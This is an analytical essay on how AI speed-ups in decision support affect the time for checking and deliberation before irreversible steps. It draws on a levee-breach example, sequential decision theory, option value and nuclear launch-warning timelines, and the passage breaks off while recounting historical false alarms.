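# How AI speed-ups change the time people have before irreversible decisions

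## Where the time before a decision goes

A decision-support system is software that informs or advises a person who keeps the authority to decide. Armed forces, hospitals and software teams use such systems, many of them now built on AI, and speed is a large part of their appeal. In March 2026 the US admiral Brad Cooper wrote that AI tools can turn work that took hours, sometimes days, into seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a brief for a research centre at Georgetown University, opens its case for wider military use with his remark.

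Before a decision, someone has to notice an event, piece together the reports about it and draw up possible responses. When a machine does this work faster, people have to choose how to use the time it saves. They can check the answer more carefully, or they can act sooner, take on the next case or manage with a smaller staff. This choice matters a great deal when the decision ends in an irreversible step, though it may matter little when they can revisit the decision the next day.

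### The parts of a decision

The decision window is the time from the first detectable sign of an event to the last moment at which an action can still have its effect. Suppose a river is rising towards a town, and engineers can spare the town by blowing a gap in a levee upstream and flooding farmland instead. The window opens when a gauge first shows the rise, and it closes when a gap in the levee would no longer lower the water in time.

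Sensing comes first, through the gauges and perhaps a phone call from a farmer. Information fusion then combines reports from several sensors or sources into one account of what is happening, here how much water is coming and when. In option generation, the staff draw up possible actions for the decider to choose from (military staffs call each one a course of action). Verification means checking whether the information and the proposed options are correct, since a gauge may, for example, have debris in it. Challenge means deliberately looking for reasons why the favoured interpretation or option is wrong, for instance that the river will crest below the town's flood wall, so there is no need to flood anything. Deliberation time is the time people spend weighing the options, not counting verification and challenge. Commitment is the step after which people can't undo the decision, or can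 do so only with great effort or loss. At the levee, it comes when the charge goes off. The margin is the part of the window still unused at that moment.

Military theory lists fewer stages. Its best-known model is the observe-orient-decide-act loop of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers and robots work together, Boyd's loop and the similar sense-decide-act cycle are meant to gain an advantage by sensing, deciding and acting faster. The paper describes a conflict between the wish to use AI's speed for this and the need for human control. Neither model has a separate stage for checking, so a staff that thinks in these terms can easily overlook the time checking takes.

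The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method called IDHEAS for estimating how likely a nuclear power plant's control-room crew is to fail. Analysts who use it must allow for the time a crew needs to confirm an alarm, verify a diagnosis and reach any agreement a decision requires. They may not assume that crews only read cues, follow procedures and act, because colleagues also check each other's work and other alarms go off in the meantime.

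### A thirty-minute example

The stages and the margin together fill the window, which gives a simple identity:

decision window = sensing and fusion + option generation + verification and challenge + deliberation + margin

Let the last useful moment at the levee be minute 30, and take some invented figures for the same staff without and with AI.

| Minutes spent on | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
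| Sensing and fusion | 10 | 4 |
| Option generation | 6 | 1 |
| Verification and challenge | 4 | 6 |
| Deliberation | 5 | 5 |
| Margin | 5 | 14 |
| Decision window | 30 | 30 |

AI saves eleven minutes, six in sensing and fusion and five in option generation. The window is still thirty minutes long because the river moves as fast as before. The engineers used two of the saved minutes for more checking and the other nine to decide earlier, at minute 16 instead of minute 25. The technology did not require this split, and with the same AI they could have kept the decision at minute 25 and checked for fifteen minutes instead of the original four.

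The engineers might even have needed the fifteen minutes that the AI saved them to check its output. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that checking an AI system's output may take as much time as the system saves, or more. Even a very accurate system occasionally makes errors that nobody can predict case by case, including some that no person would make, and its reasons are often opaque. The argument rests on known weaknesses of machine learning, not on measured checking times, so it shows only that checking could take this long. In the levee example, fifteen minutes of checking would cancel the saving, and twenty would leave the engineers no time before the window closed.

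Nuclear engineers use nearly the same calculation. In 2012 guidelines on fires in nuclear power plants, the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, measure the time from the start of the event until action no longer does any good, typically because something has been irreversibly damaged. They subtract the delay before the crew acknowledges the cue to act, then compare what is left with the time the crew needs to think and to carry out the action. The time for carrying it out includes walking to the equipment, collecting tools and putting on protective clothing. The levee example leaves out this time by assuming that the charges are already in place.

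In practice, the stages overlap, as when staff draft options while reports are still coming in. If two tasks run at the same time, only the one that delays the commitment should count. Otherwise the stages will add up to more than the time that passed.

Time spent deliberating may not replace time spent generating options. Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, a military and a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, point out in *Algorithms of war* (2023) that planners come to understand a situation by making the plan. People who receive a finished course of action from a machine skip that work, so they are likely to understand less about the situation and the people in it. On this view, the five minutes cut from option generation were partly spent thinking about the river, and people now begin the unchanged five minutes of deliberation with a poorer understanding of it.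 Stewart and Hinds therefore distrust the claim that faster preparation will leave commanders more time for patience at the end, and they argue that slowness helps people throughout the process, not only at the last step.

### Uses of the saved time

The identity covers one decision at a time, so it captures more checking, more deliberation and an earlier commitment, but not more decisions or fewer staff. A team handling cases like the levee one after another would get through about nineteen in an eight-hour shift at 25 minutes each, and thirty at 16 minutes. Its throughput, the number of decisions it makes in a given period, would rise by more than half. Each case would still have a margin of fourteen minutes on paper, but the team would spend those minutes on the next case. If the number of cases stayed at nineteen, the employer could cut staff hours by roughly a third, and may lose the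 people who would have done the checking.

Time saved by AI can go towards using fewer people or making more decisions, and the US Army's experience with the Maven Smart System, AI software that brings battlefield data together, has examples of both. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people in one Army corps did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 in 2003, though AI may not account for the whole difference over those nineteen years. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes an earlier report from the same research centre, which describes the ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Committing earlier can also be useful. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see a chance to shorten the planning of daily air sorties, which now needs 72 hours of lead time.

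All these uses compete for the same minutes. *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) sets out a "law of stretched systems" that suggests which tend to win. The law holds that every system operates at the limit of its capacity, and that people exploit any improvement to reach a new intensity and tempo of activity. The paper's leading illustration is a review of the Gulf War by Cordesman and Wagner, who found that much of the equipment was meant to ease the burden on its operators, but commanders used it to demand more, faster and more complex work from them. Making work more complex is another way to use saved time, and it is easy to miss because it doesn't show up in measures of time or headcount.

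Woods based his law on observational studies, and he names health care, air traffic management and aircraft cockpits as fields with the same pattern. The law is a reason to expect saved time to shift towards output wherever an organisation is under pressure to perform, but it doesn't help predict how much time will shift or whether a rule could prevent some of that shift.

### Margins and steps that nobody can undo

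In a nuclear plant, a margin of fourteen minutes would often be safer than one of five. The NRC expresses margin as spare time divided by the time the crew requires. By that measure, the levee team's margin is 20 per cent without AI and 87.5 per cent with it. Spare time allows for differences between crews. In one example from the fire guidelines, the quickest operators align a valve in 15 to 20 minutes, but some need up to 35, and analysts should use 35. The NRC also notes in its account of IDHEAS that spare time can give a crew the chance to recover from an error before the window closes.

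AI protects the levee team against being late, but it doesn't give them a chance to recover from an error. If fusion overran by eight minutes, the engineers with AI would commit at minute 24, still in time, while the engineers without it would arrive at minute 33 and find the town flooded. But suppose a technician rings at minute 20 to say that the gauge was faulty and the river is not rising. Without AI, the engineers have just finished their checks and are about to weigh the options, so they stop. With AI, they blew up the levee at minute 16, and the ten minutes of margin they have left can't help because the farms are already under water.

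Some of the evidence that might arrive in those minutes comes at a pace software cannot change. Stewart and Hinds give the example of a pattern of life, the military term for an assessment of who lives and moves in an area and when. Observers can build one only as fast as people go about their day. After a US drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the general in charge said his forces had not had "the luxury of time" to develop one. Stewart and Hinds think older footage would not have helped much, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people moved around the city.

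Waiting is not always right. A bleeding patient gets worse with each minute a surgeon waits, and an engineer who lets minute 30 pass also cannot undo that choice.

Irreversibility is also a matter of degree, depending on how difficult or harmful a step is to undo and how long undoing it remains possible. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A surgeon can close an incision, leaving a wound and some risk of infection, but cannot restore an organ after destroying it. A software team that can revert a change within two minutes has hardly committed itself by releasing it, unless the change deletes or leaks customers' data while it is live. When people can reverse an action for a while, they are committed only once undoing it becomes impossible or does too much harm. If the engineers had opened a sluice gate at minute 16 and been able to shut it until minute 22, the technician's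 call would have reached them in time, and the water would have damaged a few fields at most.

Other people's reactions can also make a step hard to undo. Dennis Phua's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, distinguishes internal alerts and reversible readiness measures from visible troop movements, public signals and commitments to allies. A government can order its ships back to port, but the opponent has seen them leave and may have begun its own preparations. Phua wants leaders to ask four things before acting on an AI-enabled warning: whether others can see the response, whether they could reverse it if later information changed the assessment, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows their options before they are confident of what the warning means.

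Phua argues that leaders can take precautions before they understand what is happening, because AI speeds up sensing, fusion and option generation far more than it speeds up judgements about an opponent's intentions. Leaders also often need less confidence to take a precaution than to interpret an event. He bases this argument on how crises work in general and cites no crisis in which AI has had this effect.

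### Who sets the deadline

At the levee, the river determines the deadline. Amoroso and colleagues call a shortage of time "inherent scarcity" when outside events cause it, as in nuclear early warning, where a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. They call scarcity "induced" when an organisation creates it by setting its own pace, and their example is the reported pressure on Israeli personnel to approve bombing targets as fast as AI systems proposed them.

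Both kinds of deadline can apply at once, as when a staff has thirty minutes but a superior wants the answer in ten. They still call for different remedies. The people who impose an induced deadline can withdraw or tighten it, but no order can extend a deadline set by a missile's flight time. If a manager sees the levee team commit at minute 16 and makes that the new limit, the team loses its fourteen minutes of margin, and an engineer who wants a seventh minute of checking has to ask for an extension.

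## How long a single decision-maker should wait

Whether the engineer at the levee should spend a seventh minute checking depends on what she could learn in that minute and how much harm the delay would do. Statisticians and economists have studied this trade-off since the 1940s, mostly for one person who decides when to stop gathering evidence and has no rival who may act first. Their results give a baseline for how to use faster evidence, and in some cases the right response is to decide much sooner.

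### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The simplest problem has two hypotheses, for example that the river will or won't top the town's flood wall, and one suitable action for each. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, gave a rule under which an investigator keeps adding cases until the total evidence is strong enough to choose, instead of fixing the number of cases in advance. The investigator decides beforehand which risks of a wrong decision are acceptable, and those risks determine how much evidence is enough.

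Evidence is easiest to add up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of a hypothesis. Log-odds of 0 mean even odds, and log-odds of 3 mean odds of about 20 to 1. Each independent piece of evidence raises or lowers the log-odds by an amount that depends on how much more likely that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Alan Turing's codebreakers worked this way during the Second World War, before Wald published his version. Gold and Shadlen (2002) describe how the team compared pairs of enciphered German messages letter by letter to find out whether the same machine setting had produced both. If it had, the letters matched about one time in 13, as they do in ordinary German text. If not, they matched about one time in 26, as random letters would. A match therefore doubled the odds of a common setting, and a mismatch lowered them by 4 per cent. The team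 used the running total to decide when to move on to the next pair, and could also use it to predict how often they would be right.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equally low error risks needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. This test keeps the average low because the investigator can stop early in clear cases, when evidence accumulates quickly.

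### What another minute is worth

The value of information is how much better someone expects to do if she sees the evidence before she chooses. To measure errors and delay in the same unit, suppose that a wrong decision at the levee does as much harm as 1,000 minutes of delay (an invented figure). At even odds, an engineer who decides at once has an expected loss of 500 minutes of delay, so a perfectly reliable answer would be worth waiting up to 500 minutes for. If she is already 99 per cent sure, the same answer is worth waiting at most 10 minutes for. If she would blow up the levee whatever the next reading showed, that reading is worth nothing to her.

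Moscarini and Smith (2001), in *The Optimal Level of Experimentation*, prove that information is most valuable when the decision-maker is indifferent between the two actions, and becomes less valuable as she grows surer of either. She chooses how much evidence to buy at once, as a firm chooses the size of a research programme, and each extra piece bought at the same time costs more than the last. More impatient decision-makers often buy evidence at a higher rate, as long as they buy any. Paying for quicker analysis can therefore be a sensible response to time pressure.

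A minute's delay may do harm because of the event itself, as with a bleeding patient, or because other cases are waiting. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, by Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, shows that people who want as many correct answers per unit of time as possible have a best balance of speed and accuracy. Course slides from Princeton University define this reward rate as the chance of a correct answer divided by the time each case takes, including the pause before the next one. When the queue is long, it can be best to decide very quickly. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, by Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), cites work by Vul and colleagues in which a single observation is the best sample under a range of conditions. The reward rate counts a wrong answer only as the lack of a right one, which may be adequate for a laboratory task but leaves out the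 harm a wrong decision can do, such as flooding farms for no reason.

### Deciding sooner with faster evidence

Let the engineer start at even odds and stop when her log-odds reach plus A or minus A. If the evidence comes in smoothly, she stops at odds of exactly e^A to 1, so her chance of error is

error = 1/(1 + e^A)

Let v be the average amount by which a minute of evidence moves the log-odds towards the truth. When she stops, the log-odds stand at A in the right direction if she is correct and at A in the wrong direction if she isn't. Their average is A × (1 − 2 × error), which equals A tanh(A/2). They have moved towards the truth at an average of v per minute, so

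expected time = A tanh(A/2)/v

The Princeton slides have both formulas in other symbols. With an error costing 1,000 delay-minutes, the engineer should choose A to minimise

expected loss = 1,000/(1 + e^A) + A tanh(A/2)/v

A higher threshold lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where the two effects cancel, and calculus gives the condition

e^A − e^−A + 2A = 1,000v

This is the symmetric case of a more general condition in Gonçalves (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*. Solving it for several rates of evidence gives these illustrative results:

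| Evidence per minute (v) | Best threshold (A) | Chance of error | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.25 | 44% | 31 minutes |
| 0.01 | 1.86 | 13% | 136 minutes |
| 0.1 | 4.51 | 1.1% | 44 minutes |
| 0.5 | 6.19 | 0.2% | 12.3 minutes |
| 5 | 8.51 | 0.02% | 1.7 minutes |

Suppose AI raises the rate of evidence from 0.5 to 5. The engineer's best expected decision time then falls from about 12 minutes to under 2, and her chance of error falls from about 0.2 to 0.02 per cent. If she kept her old threshold, she would finish in 1.2 minutes with the old error rate, but she does better to spend another half-minute and make a tenth as many mistakes. That half-minute is only about 4 per cent of the eleven minutes saved, so nearly all of the saving should go to an earlier decision.

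She can raise her threshold only if she knows the evidence has improved. Gonçalves points out that someone who can't tell an easy problem from a hard one may use the same threshold for both. If she did that at the levee, her expected loss would be 3.3 delay-minutes instead of 1.9.

Much of her speed in both cases depends on being free to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If a rule made her study every case for the same length of time, she would need 33 minutes at the slower rate to get the error down to 0.2 per cent, compared with an average of 12.3 minutes when she can stop early.

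Higher stakes lengthen the wait only modestly. If an error were as bad as 10,000 minutes of delay instead of 1,000, the best expected wait would rise from 12.3 to 17 minutes at the slower rate, and from 1.7 to 2.2 at the faster one. A little more good evidence is enough because each extra unit of log-odds cuts the remaining chance of error by almost two-thirds. On this calculation, the prospect of great and lasting harm from a wrong step doesn't by itself justify a long delay.

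These formulas assume that the engineer knows how informative her evidence is, that every minute brings something new, that each minute of delay does the same amount of harm, and that no deadline cuts her study short. They also assume that she makes perfect use of whatever she sees. Finding out how real people use extra time requires experiments.

### When faster evidence should slow people down

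In the upper rows of the table, by contrast, the best expected time grows from 31 minutes to 136 as the rate of evidence rises from 0.001 to 0.01. At the lower rate, the engineer should stop after a short look and accept odds close to a coin toss, because she would learn little even from a long study. With ten times as much evidence per minute, a long study becomes worthwhile. Gonçalves proves a general result for the model: as evidence improves, choices always become more accurate, while the expected time first rises and then falls.

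Suppose an engineer who has not yet studied the question is already 80 per cent sure that the river will top the wall, and faces the same penalty for error. Below a rate of about 0.0065, no amount of study is worth the delay, so she should act immediately and accept a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. At a rate of 0.01, she should study for 53 minutes on average, which lowers her chance of being wrong to about 13 per cent.

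Similarly, doctors sometimes treat a suspected infection straight away because no test can identify it in time. If a new test gives a useful result within an hour, some of them should start waiting for it. A hospital that measured only the time to treatment would record a slowdown, even though the decisions had improved.

Skill has the same effect as faster evidence. In an extension of the model, Gonçalves lets people differ in how burdensome they find mental effort. More able people always choose better, but they spend less time on simple problems and more on very hard ones. He warns against inferring ability or difficulty from response times alone.

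### Why quick decisions are often the accurate ones

The engineer's threshold stays the same however long she has worked. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, trace this result to Wald and to Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, and show that it requires her to know how much better one action is than the other and to be unsure only which one is better. If the evidence is still balanced after an hour, she attributes this to bad luck and carries on.

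Often the decision-maker doesn't know how much better one action is than another. Suppose the engineers have decided to breach the levee and are choosing between two sites. If they still can't tell which is better after an hour of study, the sites are probably about equally good, so the choice hardly matters and they should pick one. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the threshold in such problems must eventually shrink towards zero, roughly in proportion to one over the time already spent. A staff that demands the same certainty throughout will spend the most time choosing between nearly equal options.

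Fudenberg and colleagues (2018) show that when the threshold shrinks, an outside observer will find that earlier decisions are more likely to be right on average, provided the decider's initial beliefs are sound. People stop early when they happen to receive clear evidence, which is more common when the problem is easy. These effects outweigh the extra information that slower deciders collect. Even so, the same people would have more information if someone forced them to continue.

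An organisation that finds its fastest decisions were its best can't conclude that hurrying the others would improve them. Timing alone also can't prove that people stopped too soon. The 2015 paper shows that almost any pattern of stopping is optimal under some assumption about how much is lost by waiting, so an auditor can't judge whether a delay was worthwhile without knowing how much was lost with each minute.

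### When waiting is free until a deadline

Now suppose that a breach works equally well at any moment in the next twenty minutes and not at all after that. The engineer loses nothing by waiting before the deadline, so she should use the whole twenty minutes, or at least wait until no further evidence could change her mind.

After a fixed time t, her chance of error is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −√(vt/2). At a rate of 0.5, this is 1.3 per cent after twenty minutes. At a rate of 5, she has the same amount of evidence after two minutes. If she commits then, her chance of error is still 1.3 per cent, and she gains nothing by acting eighteen minutes sooner, since an earlier breach is no better than a later one. If she uses all twenty minutes, the formula gives a chance of error below one in a trillion. The same AI justified a decision in under two minutes when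 delay carried a penalty, but here it gives her no reason to decide earlier.

Many real problems have both a cost of waiting and a deadline. Fudenberg and colleagues note that the threshold then falls over time, even if the cost per minute stays constant, because the engineer has less and less time left to learn. If the exact deadline is uncertain, she also needs to leave some margin.

### Keeping an irreversible step open

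In the calculations so far, the engineer collects evidence through her own study. Other evidence, like the technician's call about the faulty gauge, arrives only with time. Environmental economists worked out how much it is worth to wait for such evidence before an irreversible step. They introduced a quantity called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) opens with Allen Kneese's complaint that pollution studies treated uncertain damage as certain. Claude Henry published on the same problem that year.

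Suppose that a breach now would do 40 units of damage to the farms. If nobody acts, the engineers think there is a 50% chance that the river will top the wall, which would do 100 units of damage to the town. Doing nothing therefore leads to 50 units of damage on average. If the engineers compare only these 50 units with the 40 from a breach now, they should set off the charge immediately.

But suppose a town upstream will report in an hour whether the river has crested. A breach then would do 46 units of damage, because the engineers would have to let out more water. If they wait for the report, there is an even chance they will need the breach, so their expected loss is 23. Without the report, waiting would mean a loss of 46. The difference, also 23, is the quasi-option value of waiting.

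Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* made a related idea familiar to students of business investment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how this investment version relates to the one he developed with Arrow. One way to put the investment version is to compare a decider who can wait with one who must act now or never. The engineers would lose 40 if they had to choose now and 23 if they can wait, so the option is worth 17, which is also the value of the report in the whole decision problem. The option is worth less than the quasi-option value because it subtracts the 6 units of extra damage from a later breach. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that the value of information and the option value in Arrow, Fisher and Henry's sense are different quantities, though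 one sets a bound on the other.

The case for waiting is weaker if the engineers can undo the step, as they could with a sluice gate. Suppose they could limit the damage to 5 units by shutting the gate after an hour if the report was good. Opening it immediately would then lead to an average loss of 22.5 units, slightly less than waiting would.

The case for delay also weakens if the engineers will learn nothing by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stresses that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. But some information comes only from acting. A software team that waits a week may learn nothing about how a change behaves under real traffic, while releasing it to 1 per cent of users could teach them a lot and harm few people.

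AI can't make the upstream town's report arrive sooner, but it can reduce how much the engineers would still learn from it. If they become more than 87 per cent sure that the river will top the wall, they should breach the levee now, because the expected loss from waiting for the report would exceed 40. Fast AI evidence therefore justifies giving up the option to wait only if it really supports more than 87 per cent confidence.

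### Errors that more data cannot remove

The one-in-a-trillion chance of error in the deadline example assumes that each minute's evidence is independent of the rest, which no engineer could honestly claim. Moscarini and Smith observe that laboratories working at the same time often duplicate each other's discoveries, so independent evidence becomes increasingly hard to produce. The problem can be worse with an AI system, because one fault can affect everything it produces. If the system misreads the units of a river gauge, a thousand more readings from that gauge will repeat the mistake, and people relying on the system will grow more confident in a wrong answer.

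Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a fault like this, and that it always leads to the wrong decision. Then nobody can be more than 99 per cent sure, which is odds of 99 to 1, however much data the AI processes. The best threshold in the fast case was odds of about 5,000 to 1. The engineer can't reach that with this AI's output alone, even if her screen shows those odds.

She could spend five minutes on an independent check, for instance by telephoning someone who can see the river. Say the check catches 80 per cent of such faults. As before, an error costs 1,000 delay-minutes, so the check prevents an expected loss of

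0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8 delay-minutes

The check costs five, so she should make it. If the chance of a fault were 0.5 per cent, the check would save only four and she should skip it. She breaks even at 0.625 per cent. These figures are illustrative too.

With the check, the engineer decides after an average of 6.7 minutes instead of 1.7. That is still much less than the 12.3 minutes she needed without AI, but about half of the time saved now goes to checking and further evidence. When a common fault wasn't possible, the right share was 4 per cent. So the main reason to spend saved time on verification is that the AI can't reveal some faults by processing more of the same data.

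The possibility of a fault also limits when AI is worth using. The slower method had a total expected loss of 14.4 delay-minutes. If that method has no common fault of its own, unchecked AI does worse than it once the chance of a fault exceeds about 1.2 per cent. AI with the five-minute check does worse once the chance exceeds about 3.7 per cent. Assuming no common fault favours the slower method, since people reading gauges by hand can also misread the units every time.

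As the harm from an error grows, the check gains value much faster than further data does. If an error is as bad as 10,000 minutes of delay and the chance of a fault is 1 per cent, the check saves the equivalent of 80 minutes of delay, ten times as much as before. The same increase in harm added only half a minute to the time the engineer should spend on the AI's own evidence. When a step is irreversible and a mistake would be very harmful, the extra effort should go mostly into evidence that doesn't share the AI's faults.

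The check has to be independent for this to work. A second AI system that uses the same gauge might catch 30 per cent of the faults instead of 80, and would then save three delay-minutes, too few to justify spending five. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to correct faults and the false alarms that cast doubt on correct answers, both of which reduce the value of checking.

People will rarely know whether the chance of a fault is 1 per cent or half that. In 200 past cases, they would expect two faults at the higher rate and one at the lower, too small a difference to tell the rates apart. They can still decide sensibly, because only the average of their estimates matters here. Someone who thinks 0.5 and 2 per cent are equally likely should use 1.25 per cent and make the check.

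If waiting does no harm until a hard deadline, the engineer should make the five-minute check even if the chance of a fault is 0.5 per cent, unless the check might delay the breach past the last useful moment.

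## Faster warning when the deadline is set from outside

If Russia fired missiles at the United States, their flight time would set the deadline for an American response. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) take about half an hour to arrive, and their targets would include American ICBMs in fixed silos. Launch on warning means firing those silo missiles when sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads can destroy them. Lewis explains in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, that the president can give this order alone and that nobody can countermand it if the alarm turns out to be false. A few extra minutes to check the alarm would therefore be very valuable.

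### Half an hour, stage by stage

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a detailed timeline that starts when a Russian missile lifts off. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote it for Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. The times in the table are his, and the last column is an inference from the tasks he describes.

| Minute | What happens | What limits the speed |
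|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The missile rises until an infrared satellite detects its plume | Physics |
| 1–4 | Warning teams analyse the data and report no, medium or high confidence in a threat | Data and analysis |
| 4–9 | Officials notify the president and connect advisers | Reaching people |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command explains the threat and the options, and recommends one | Talking |
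| 10–17 | The president hears updates, may confer, and decides; ground radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15 | Judgement, and the radars' view |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves their identity; the Pentagon's war room transmits the order | Procedure |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock the missiles | Procedure |
| 22–27 | The ICBMs leave their silos | Machinery |
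| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | Physics |

In this scenario the president has to decide by minute 17, because carrying out the order takes ten more minutes and warheads could start arriving at minute 27. The decision window lasts sixteen minutes, from the first satellite detection at minute 1 to minute 17. Assessment takes three minutes, notification five and the briefing one, which leaves the president seven minutes to decide, with no margin.

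Briefers keep updating the president during those seven minutes, which leaves less time for deliberation. The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and about ten other senior people may join the call, but Blair notes that some fail to connect in time, both in exercises and in real events. Those who do connect only listen unless the president asks for their views. The radars provide some verification, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to challenge the favoured interpretation.

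Lewis estimates that the president would have much less time, at best two or three minutes to weigh the options. The two estimates may differ partly because Blair's seven minutes include updates and conversation. Estimates of the flight time also vary. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a paper on weapons that approach their targets through low orbit, puts an ICBM's flight time at 30 to 35 minutes over 9,000 to 10,000 kilometres. Five more minutes of flight would give a president more extra time than eliminating the whole assessment stage.

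AI could help mainly in that stage, when warning teams work out where the missile came from, what kind of booster it has and how it is climbing. Even perfect software would have to wait for some of this evidence, because the booster burns for four to seven minutes and its path becomes clear only as it rises. After minute 4, most of the time is spent reaching people and talking to them, which faster analysis would not shorten, though better telephone links might save a minute.

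Software also can't make radars detect missiles sooner, because the missiles must first come into view. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* gives a timeline in which radars detect an ICBM's warheads at minute 10 but an orbital weapon only at minute 15. In an orbital attack, the president would therefore wait five minutes longer for evidence from a second type of sensor, however quickly computers processed the satellite data.

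If AI saved two of the three minutes of assessment, which is generous, the briefing would end at minute 8 instead of minute 10. On Blair's figures, the president would then have nine minutes instead of seven, an increase of less than a third. On Lewis's estimate, two or three minutes would become four or five, which is nearly double.

### The claim that AI buys time

Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that if developers can build effective algorithms for early warning, recognising a launch faster "could buy back time" for the person who must decide how to respond. The extra time could allow more deliberate thinking and reduce the pressure to launch hastily on a false warning. Horowitz presents this as a possibility, because armed forces have too little experience with AI in nuclear systems to test it.

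*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could improve how warning data is verified and presented, as well as how it is processed. Military leaders have committed in general terms to using AI. According to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon is modernising nuclear command and communications and integrating AI. His remark is evidence that AI is coming to nuclear forces, but it doesn't show that a president would get more time.

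Amoroso and colleagues call the hope of buying time an illusion. They agree that decision-makers need as much time as possible, and want it to be "quality" time in which people can examine whether an attack is real. Their objection that checking may use up the saved time is especially strong here, because a single false report of missiles could start a nuclear war, so people would have to check every alarm. They also see a legal reason to check. The law on self-defence requires a response to be necessary and proportionate, and lawyers have not settled whether an honest mistake about being under attack can excuse a state that strikes back.

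The dispute is about the sign of a simple difference:

net gain = processing time saved − verification time added

The second term covers only the checking that the AI makes necessary beyond what warning teams already do. Like the overlapping tasks at the levee, this checking counts only if it delays the decision. Horowitz's view and that of Amoroso and colleagues could both be right, depending on when the check takes place.

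### A false alarm with and without a check

Suppose a fault makes an AI warning system report a launch at minute 2, two minutes earlier than today's teams would. Officers can expose the fault by comparing the system's output with raw satellite data, which takes three minutes. These figures are invented, but the times for the other stages are Blair's.

| Arrangement | Net gain | President's time in a real attack | What happens to the false alarm |
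|---|---|---|---|
| No added check | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | It reaches the president as a confident warning |
| Check before notifying the president | −1 minute | 6 minutes | Officers stop it at minute 5, before anyone calls |
| Check while officials set up the call | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | Officers stop it at minute 5, before the briefing |

If officers finish checking before they notify anyone, the president ends up with less time than without AI, as Amoroso and colleagues fear. If they check while officials are setting up the call, the check doesn't delay the briefing, because setting up the call takes five minutes anyway. However, officials may then wake the president for nothing. A six-minute check would delay the briefing by one minute, reducing the time gained from AI from two minutes to one, and any check longer than seven minutes would leave the president with less time than without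 AI.

The first arrangement has the same net gain as the third but is the most dangerous. Time saved on a false alarm is useful only if someone uses it to find out that the alarm is false. The AI could also add to the danger by moving the briefing ahead of the radar evidence. In Blair's timeline, deliberation begins at minute 10, just as radar evidence starts to arrive. If AI moves the start to minute 8, a president who needs only two minutes will decide at minute 10 instead of minute 12, and may do so before hearing the radar evidence.

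An order at minute 10 saves no more silo missiles than an order at minute 17. As in the levee example where waiting did no harm until a deadline, the president should use the whole window, and a rule could require staff to hold any launch order until the radar data arrive. This no longer applies if the attack might kill the president or cut communications before the window closes. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Pentagon, describes an attack on the national leadership as the most worrying threat to decision time.

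### Why the second sensor matters more than speed

An accurate warning system can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a quiet day is one in a million, and the AI never misses an attack but reports a false one every 100,000 days. The odds that an alarm on such a day is real are then

(1/1,000,000) ÷ (1/100,000) = 1 to 10

which is a chance of about 9 per cent. Now let the radars confirm the attack, and suppose that they would wrongly do so only one time in 1,000. If their errors have nothing to do with the AI's, the odds rise a thousandfold to 100 to 1, or about 99 per cent. Two extra minutes spent looking at the first alarm would do nothing comparable.

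On a day of severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000, the AI's alarm alone, with the same sensors, would raise the estimated chance to about 99 per cent. Chambers and colleagues count warning teams' attention to the international situation as a safeguard. It protects against a false alarm on a quiet day, but makes one more believable during a crisis.

Nobody could confirm the AI's assumed error rate by watching it run, because one false alarm in 100,000 days is one in 274 years. Developers also couldn't train it on many real attacks, and Horowitz points out that having to use simulated ones increases the risk of a flaw in the algorithm. He also warns that governments which trust such a system completely may cut the number of watch officers. They would then lose the people who could do the three-minute check.

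### What people did with the minutes they had

Four false alarms show how people have used the time before a nuclear decision. In 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the American missile warning system. Officers checked the data directly from the satellites and radars and found no missiles. In 1980, a faulty computer chip made the system display another Soviet attack. The number of missiles on the screens kept changing erratically, and the sensors again detected none.

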